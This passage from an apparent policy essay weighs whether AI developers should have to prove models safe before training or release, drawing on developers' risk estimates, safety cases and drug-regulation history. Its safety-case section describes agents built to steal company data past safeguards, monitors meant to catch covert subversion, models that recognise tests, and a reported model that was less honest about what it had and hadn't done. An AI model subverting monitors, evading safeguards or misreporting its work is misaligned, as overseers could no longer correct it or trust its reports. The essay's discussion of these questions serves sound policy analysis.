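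How much a delay hurts a developer's competitive position also depends on the stage at which the developer has to stop. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If regulators take three months to review each finished model while the company trains the next one, customers still get American models five months before comparable foreign ones in every generation. If the company has to stop work for three months before each training run, it loses three more months each time, and the lead is gone by the third generation. The foreign-rival objection is therefore much stronger against requiring proof before training than against requiring it before release. Advocates who want proof before training most need an international agreement.

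Countries have made such agreements before. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer banned its members from importing chlorofluorocarbons from countries that hadn't joined. The ban worked like the fine in the game, except that it penalized countries outside the agreement, and every country eventually signed. Under a missile treaty from the same year, American and Soviet inspectors each spent thirteen years checking what left one of the other country's missile plants.

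Some parts of an AI agreement would be easier to check than others. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power, but they would find it much harder to tell what the chips were calculating or whether a developer had tested the resulting model honestly. The finished model would also be far easier to hide than a missile, because it is a file.

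Inspectors could deter breaches without catching all of them. In the game, a penalty of 10 would deter a country that expected inspectors to catch just over one breach in ten. But governments are often unwilling to impose such a large penalty on a powerful country.

The chance of an agreement also depends on what each government fears. If the danger is an AI system that escapes human control, a disaster in one country could hurt the others just as badly, so each has some reason to be careful whatever the rest do. If each government mainly fears that another will win, then e is close to 1 and the formula predicts a dangerous race. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, "to avoid a race to the bottom". Shared rules would be useful even between allies, since a developer could otherwise move to whichever country required the least proof.

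Until there is an agreement, a legislature could make the duty conditional, as Anthropic did with its own promise. Developers would have to prove safety while they were clearly ahead, and the government could relax the standard if a foreign rival was about to overtake them. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival was. The decision would at least belong to an official rather than the company that wanted to sell the model, but the official might be just as anxious about falling behind.

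## What follows from developers' own estimates of catastrophe

The heads of several AI companies have said publicly that the race to develop AI could end in disaster. Advocates often quote them, because it seems strange for a company to warn of a catastrophe and then wait for someone else to prove that one is coming.

### What the developers have said

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined many scientists in declaring that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei also signed the declaration, the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories gave no probability and asked for no particular law. Governments prepare for pandemics without asking anyone to prove that one won't happen, so the signatories endorsed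 early action but not a burden of proof on developers.

In an interview in October 2023, Amodei also put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2025, he told a conference in Washington that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the first figure as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei was also counting misuse, conflict between countries and societies that couldn't cope. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that the later figure was similarly broad. Amodei's estimate for extinction alone would presumably be lower, and he gave no timeframe for either figure.

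Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October so that it could sell shares to the public. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned in the filing that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or let them act with great autonomy. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the danger depends on whether developers act "responsibly". Both passages are about advanced AI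 in general, and neither includes a probability.

### Three arguments from one warning

Advocates use these statements in three ways. They treat a developer's warning as evidence that AI is dangerous. They also treat it as an admission, and argue that a developer who believes its own warning must justify each release. Finally, they argue that a developer who gives such a warning loses the right to demand that others prove the danger.

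Suppose an AI developer says its work has a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developer is good at judging such risks, the estimate is evidence of the danger. Even if it is a poor judge, given what it believes, it can't reasonably continue without checking the risk. It also can't fairly demand that the public prove the danger first. But this argument doesn't establish what regulators should require of developers who have given no estimate.

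Josh Becker, a Californian state senator, made a similar comparison when he asked whether people would board an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. He also cited Anthropic's acknowledgement of existential risk. Yet the bill he was promoting would make developers devote a share of their research to safety, report the amount and have it independently verified. A developer might do all of that without reducing the risk.

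### Comparing 25 per cent with the limit for a reactor

Amodei's 25 per cent and the American design target for nuclear reactors, one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, measure different things, so the 2,500-fold difference between them is not a like-for-like comparison. The nuclear target is a yearly rate for one reactor, while Amodei's figure is the chance of at least one catastrophe across the whole AI industry over a period he didn't state.

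The United States has about 94 working reactors. If each only just met the target for 40 years, the chance of at least one core-damage accident would be about 31 per cent, which is higher than Amodei's figure. The harm is also different, since about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 and nobody died in the accident.

A fairer comparison uses one person's chance of being killed in a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal, set in 1986, is that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, or roughly 1 in 2 million a year. If only a tenth of Amodei's 25 per cent were the risk of extinction, and it were spread over 50 years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is a thousand times the nuclear goal and about as high as the risk from all ordinary accidents together.

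The one-tenth share for extinction and the 50-year period are invented, but even if extinction were only a hundredth of the total, the risk would still be a hundred times the nuclear goal. If Amodei's figure is right, AI could meet that goal only if extinction were a tiny part of the total.

### One release at a time

A regulator would usually have to judge one model, not the whole future of AI. Suppose the 25 per cent covers 20 releases, each with the same independent chance r of causing the catastrophe. Then

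(1 − r)^20 = 0.75

and r is about 1.4 per cent. That is roughly 1,400 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for the gravest dangers.

Developers' reports on particular models are much more reassuring. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk that sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. Both assessments can be true if most of the danger comes from later models.

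| How 25 per cent is spread over 20 releases | 1st release | 10th release | 20th release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1.4 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| Doubling each time | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 7,500 | 14 per cent |

If the risk doubled each time, a developer could honestly rate the first ten models as very low risk. The releases may also not be independent. Amodei might mean there is a one-in-four chance that very capable AI will be impossible to control, which would make disaster almost certain once somebody builds it. If so, nineteen harmless releases would be very little evidence about the twentieth.

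The two assessments also cover different dangers. Anthropic notes in its scaling policy that the overall risk depends on several developers, but its separate report on catastrophic risk covers only its own systems, with its safeguards in place. A war between two countries racing to build AI would count towards Amodei's 25 per cent but not towards a rating of Opus 4.6.

These explanations don't justify calling every future model low-risk. If the 25 per cent estimate is right, and a good part of that risk comes from models rather than politics, somebody will eventually build a model that isn't low-risk. A regulator could reasonably ask Amodei which abilities would identify that model and what evidence would persuade him to hold it back.

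### Whether to believe the warnings

Developers know their models better than outsiders do, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously. But nobody has a record of correctly predicting civilisational catastrophe, and a warning can help the company that gives it by making its product sound powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) discussed whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating to help Anthropic's business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He replied that his concerns are genuine and that people can already verify some of what he says.

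Marketing can't easily explain all the warnings. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed the 2023 statement, had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers.

A company's choices are another clue to what it believes. Reuters reports that in a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research to safety work. That looks low for a company whose chief executive sees a one-in-four chance of disaster, although some safety research needs little computing power.

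The State of AI, a trade publication, argues that Anthropic's warning to investors deserves more weight than earlier ones because the company gave it under legal liability. It does deserve more weight as evidence that the company considers the danger possible. Anyone selling shares has a legal reason to list every risk, but that can't fully explain the warning, because other companies have the same reason and Reuters found that few, if any, had warned investors about human extinction. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

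The blogger thezvi sees the opposite bias, and thinks Anthropic played down the danger so that investors would see it as a normal company. He points out that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. If he is right, the filing understates what the company's leaders believe.

More specific admissions in the filing are better evidence than the sentence about humanity. Anthropic told investors that a model's awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Reuters. It also conceded that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", Bloomberg Law reports. These admissions concern Anthropic's own tests and models, outsiders can partly check them, and they make the products harder to sell. They don't show that a catastrophe is likely, but they make it harder for Anthropic to argue that a clean set of tests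 should settle whether a model is safe.

### When experts disagree by a factor of a hundred

People who don't sell AI also disagree widely about the risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. In a later project run by the institute, people who were worried about AI and people who weren't spent weeks discussing their reasons. At the end, the median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent in the other.

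A group's accuracy on other questions doesn't establish whether it is right about extinction. In the 2022 exercise, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had greatly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. But the institute found no clear connection between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about extinction.

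Small changes in a question's wording can affect estimates as much as expertise does. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Those asked about the same outcome only where people had failed to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least some of these numbers don't reflect careful calculation.

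Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have only their personal judgement. Practice at forecasting rare events doesn't help much either, because large errors are hard to detect. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 50 events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000 will usually see none of them happen, and will look almost as accurate as someone who gave the right number.

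This is a strong objection to treating Amodei's 25 per cent as a measurement, and to any law that used it to calculate a limit, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. It also creates a problem for the advocates' own scheme, because if nobody can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk, a regulator can't check a developer's claim that its model's risk is below 1 in 100,000. Tokson's reply, that past cases such as invasive species give some guidance, would narrow the range only a little.

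### How far an admission binds

The argument from admission still holds despite this objection because it doesn't depend on the number being accurate. An opinion writer in Common Dreams makes it this way, urging Congress to "take the companies at their word". He wants to require any frontier developer to get a federal licence before it sells shares to the public, with independent evaluation before deployment and a power to pause training.

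A developer can believe in the danger and still have a consistent reason to go ahead. Suppose Amodei thinks the risk is 25 per cent with Anthropic in the race and 30 per cent without it. By his own estimate, Anthropic would then raise the risk by stopping alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects "doomerism" and expects humanity to prevail if it faces the risks squarely. His 25 per cent estimate is therefore not an admission that releasing the next Claude would raise the total risk. He still needs to support the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, and he has little reason to oppose a duty that binds his rivals too.

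Anthropic's position is weakest when it asks that the government have to prove a model is dangerous, as its draft bill does. A company that tells investors of possible existential risks, and admits that it can't fully test for them, can't credibly ask officials to presume that its models are safe. It could still object that officials might misuse a power to block models. Even if Anthropic lost the right to object at all, other people could make the same objection. Zuckerberg never signed the 2023 statement, and the customers who would wait longer for new models have made no such admissions about risk.

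The action governments should take depends on whether the companies mean what they say. Some people think governments should act in either case. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a reply to the charge of "marketing hype" that reads "Either way, governments must now step in". But if a company invents a danger to attract customers, the remedy is the law against misleading customers, and the invented danger is no reason to make the company prove that its models are safe.

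The share sale went ahead without anyone ruling on the danger. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) set a price of $83 a share, valuing the stock on sale at about $79 billion. According to the cover of the filing, no regulator had approved the securities or vouched for the prospectus. Securities law had imposed a burden of production, which Anthropic met by describing the danger. According to Bloomberg Law, orders reportedly came to several times the number of shares available. That demand is not evidence about the chance of extinction because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if everyone died.

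A law that imposed heavier duties on developers who had admitted a risk would give other developers a reason to keep quiet about it. Chemical manufacturers avoided research that could be used against them, and an AI company can avoid making estimates even more easily. Congress could prevent this by giving every frontier developer the same duty, including those that have never mentioned extinction. It would then have to justify the duty by the danger of the models, since some of the companies covered would have made no admission.

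## Whether the burden can be met and what it would cost

If Congress gave every frontier developer the same duty to prove safety, all of them might fail, and the duty would then in effect be a ban on frontier AI.

### The objection that the demand is a ban

When Wasil argued online that developers should have to show beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe, a reader replied that this amounted to banning AI development, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. The reader thought the rule would make sense if people already understood that some kinds of model were safe and wanted companies to show that they were building one of those.

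The reader also doubted that a looser version would help. Officials might accept a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to write, or they might ask for proof of something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. Wasil thought a burden of proof was quite different from a ban. But he had conceded that nobody could say concretely what evidence would be enough, and he wanted society to err on the side of caution until companies had developed the tests.

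Miotti (2025) makes a similar admission in *Taking control*. He wants companies to present evidence of safety before they build powerful systems, yet he writes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". He suggests that a regulator might, for example, require a company to show that it knows every fact its model knows, or that getting around the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. A company could estimate that cost by paying people to try, but no company can show that it knows every fact its model knows.

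Miotti's plan partly avoids the problem by banning the hardest cases. Only a new international institution could train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. Companies would have to prove safety only for models below that limit, which are weak by the standards of 2026.

### What a safety case can argue today

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A developer can make three main arguments of this kind, and each becomes harder to support as models improve.

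The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do the harm, even after testers have trained it to try. This argument works for most models on sale. But a developer can no longer use it once its model gains the ability, as happened to OpenAI when GPT-6 Astra became capable of hacking. The argument can also fail after release if somebody builds better tools for the same model.

A developer whose model could do the harm can argue instead that its safeguards will hold. For misuse, it can support this by hiring people to break through its filters and measuring how long they take. Suppose a skilled attacker needs 200 hours, which would put off most criminals. If that attacker publishes the method, the next one may need five minutes. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the developer would notice the method and block it.

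Safeguards may also have to hold against the model itself. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and other researchers sketched a safety case for an AI agent that works inside a company and might steal its data. In the sketch, testers build agents that try to steal the data, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The company then has to argue that the testers brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards will work as well in real use, and that its forecast of the risk leaves enough room for error. The first claim is the weakest, because a model may become better than its testers at finding ways around the safeguards.

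OpenAI tries to solve this by having teams of its strongest models attack its barriers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is a good way to find flaws, but the company has to trust those models to report every one they find.

The remaining argument is that the model will behave well even when nothing stops it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an attempt to check this. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, which means covertly working against the developer:

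1. Training did not reward it.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. OpenAI's models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Models that recognise tests weaken the second claim, and models that reveal less of their reasoning weaken the fourth. The third claim is about past models, and a developer's next model may be worse. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, for example, that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind those conclusions.

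OpenAI does not think it can rely on its models' good behaviour yet, so during training it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring, and gives its frontier models no live internet access. But an agent that customers want to buy has to open their files, visit websites and run other software. To sell one, the developer has to give up some of the isolation that its best-supported safety argument depends on, and rely more on the model's good behaviour, for which it has the weakest argument.

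### A developer's own attempt

OpenAI accepts a version of the advocates' demand in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. It thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it calls "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

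Under the guidelines, staff should write down their objections before a run starts, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve it. A developer would also stop the run if the model recognised tests more often than a set limit, and would store records of its agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

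By mid-November OpenAI was using safety cases and said that its new requirements were slowing its releases. This is evidence that a developer can work under a burden of proof without stopping altogether. It is weaker evidence that the burden was demanding, because OpenAI wrote the requirements and its own executives decide whether a case is good enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed all of them, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known dangers leaves out the unknown ones.

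### Asking for less than proof

One reply to the ban objection is to lower the standard of proof. If the best safety case anyone can write leaves a 5 per cent chance that a model exceeds the risk threshold, developers could meet a duty to show safety with 90 per cent confidence, but a duty to show it with 99 per cent confidence would be a ban.

A legislature could also require the developer to prove only that it took every reasonable precaution. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, an employer on trial for failing to protect people as far as was "reasonably practicable" has to show that it could not reasonably have done more. Careful employers can meet that burden, and so could a careful AI developer, but the remaining risk might still be enormous. British safety regulators therefore also treat some risks as intolerable whatever precautions a company has taken. An AI regulator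 that did the same would again have to assess how dangerous the model is.

Another reply is to demand more evidence as models become more capable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose that developers demonstrate particular safeguards at successive levels of capability. Developers would start with monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

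Amodei published his own proposals the same day. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include risk assessments before training and government power to block unsafe models. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

If requirements rose with a model's capabilities, most developers would be unaffected, and the leading ones would know what they will have to show next. Nobody would have to stop as long as researchers learned how to meet each requirement before a model reached that level. Otherwise, developers would still face a ban, only later. Developers also can't always predict which level a model will reach, so they may discover after training that they needed stronger safeguards during it.

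Some advocates accept that the duty may amount to a ban and think a ban would be right. Representative Casar responded to Amodei's proposals by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He isn't claiming that developers could meet the burden, so the objection that the duty may amount to a ban doesn't undermine his position. It is a stronger objection to advocates who present the duty as ordinary product regulation.

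Amodei still opposes a halt because he thinks that it would be infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the benefits are too great to give up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a good reason to examine each developer's methods rather than treat every model as equally dangerous, but it doesn't establish that any existing method is good enough. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so in his view it can continue while the question is open.

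If no developer can yet prove that its models are safe, requiring proof would at first stop the same models as a temporary ban. But the requirement gives developers a stronger reason than a ban does to pay for safety research, because the first company to meet it could resume development. To meet it, the company has to know what evidence the regulator would accept.

### June 2026 and the missing standard

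The US government demonstrated the problem in June 2026, when it used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5. Ball wrote that month in *What Should Be Done* that OpenAI also appeared to be restricting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He says the essay does not represent OpenAI's views.

Ball thought the voluntary testing scheme had become a licensing system, but nobody knew how to get a licence. Even the officials did not seem to know what precautions would make them comfortable with a model as capable as Mythos. Ball expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. He worried that few of them had the experience to write a good one, that they might keep it secret, and that it could be out of date by September.

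Ball's prediction was too pessimistic in one respect, because the suspension of Anthropic's models ended on 30 June. But the White House did not publish the testing framework it finished in August, so companies could find out what had satisfied officials in one negotiation but still not know what officials would require in the next.

Ball's criticism is a strong argument against a burden of proof with no published standard, but a much weaker one against a statute that defines acceptable risk and lists the evidence that counts. Legislators can't yet write a complete list, because nobody knows what would prove that a highly capable agent is trustworthy. But they could already specify how a developer should test its barriers, which results it must report, and what it must do after an escape.

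The essay also explains that a delay of a few weeks can be expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. Suppose a model cost $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month for five months, after which competition removes most of the profit. If the government holds it back for six weeks while rivals carry on, the developer loses $1.5 billion, half of what it spent on training.

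If the same review delayed every rival by six weeks, the five profitable months would start later but last just as long. The developer would still have to pay its staff and lenders during the delay, and its customers would have to wait. But a rule that applied to every developer would cost this one less than an order aimed at a single company, such as the one Anthropic received in June.

Safety research can be delayed as well. In August, Help Net Security reported that many of OpenAI's jobs involving Astra would stay on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety work because it needed that work to produce the evidence for continuing.

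### What proof before sale cost in medicine

American drug law has already shifted the burden of proof to companies, as advocates want AI law to do. Under the 1938 law, a company could normally sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the market by repeatedly finding the company's application incomplete. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

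In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's cost. The number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He found little sign that the law had kept out an unusual number of useless drugs, since doctors already tended to abandon those quickly. He concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

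The law may not have caused all of that fall. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had milder rules. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Scientists may have been running out of easy discoveries in both countries. Even so, the comparison suggests the American rules made new drugs roughly twice as expensive to develop.

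Later research has studied the harm from slow reviews more directly. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the extra speed had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe. On those figures the faster system was clearly better, and it did not move the burden of proof from drug companies back to the FDA.

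But deadlines can cause their own problems. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis.

The right standard also depends on the disease. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that a limit of roughly 25 per cent would be better for patients with advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could accept weak evidence for a model that helps with a desperate problem and could do little harm.

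These studies are good evidence that a duty to prove safety can do a lot of harm that few people notice, but their figures transfer poorly to AI. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, whereas someone waiting for a new AI model can usually use the previous one. If the new model is delayed by three months, he goes without only its improvements for that time. But if a new model could speed up research on thousands of diseases, even a small improvement might be very valuable.

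The 1962 law made drug companies run controlled trials, which were expensive but which they already knew how to do. An AI developer might spend the money and still be unable to show the regulator that its system is safe, so the fall in new products could be much larger than the one Peltzman found for drugs.

However, no single drug was likely to cause a disaster that spread beyond the people who took it. Suppose reviewing AI models led to the loss of 310,000 years of life, the top of Philipson's range. An engineered pandemic that killed a million people, each with 30 years left to live, would take 30 million. If that were the only danger, the reviews would save as many years as they lost if they reduced the chance of it by about 1 percentage point. If the chance was only 1 in 1,000, even perfect reviews would lose ten times as many years as they saved.

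### When an approval misleads

All of those calculations assume that a review finds some of the dangers. A review that finds none still takes time and can make people less careful.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. An official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger. About 40 per cent of the hazards it listed were still unresolved when the manufacturer handed it over. The people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork, because the Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years and they assumed that it was "safe anyway".

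AI developers could easily make the same mistake, since hundreds of models have gone on sale without a catastrophe. Developers who start a safety case believing the model is safe will tend to collect evidence for that belief. Asking staff to write down their objections first, as OpenAI does in its guidelines, is a sensible precaution, but it depends on managers taking the objections seriously.

Official approval also changes what customers do. Suppose a review halves the chance that a model will cause an accident at any one hospital, from 4 to 2 per cent, but ten times as many hospitals install it because it was approved. The expected number of accidents is then five times as high. The extra hospitals may still gain more than they lose, but they should not decide believing that the review removed the danger.

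Approval can protect the developer in court too. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled against a patient whose catheter had burst inside an artery. It held that because the FDA had approved the device before sale, federal law blocked his claims that the design and label were unsafe. A year later the Court refused to give a drug manufacturer similar protection over a warning label. The results differed largely because Congress had restricted claims under state law in the law on devices but not in the law on drugs.

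Congress would face the same choice over AI. If approval blocked lawsuits, a developer that got a weak safety case past an overworked agency would be free from both kinds of control. Congress could instead decide that approval is no defence in court and that it lapses when the developer retrains the model or connects it to new software. It could also require the approval to list the untested dangers. In the example with forty routes to misuse, a hospital could then read about the fifteen untested ones before giving the model access to its records.
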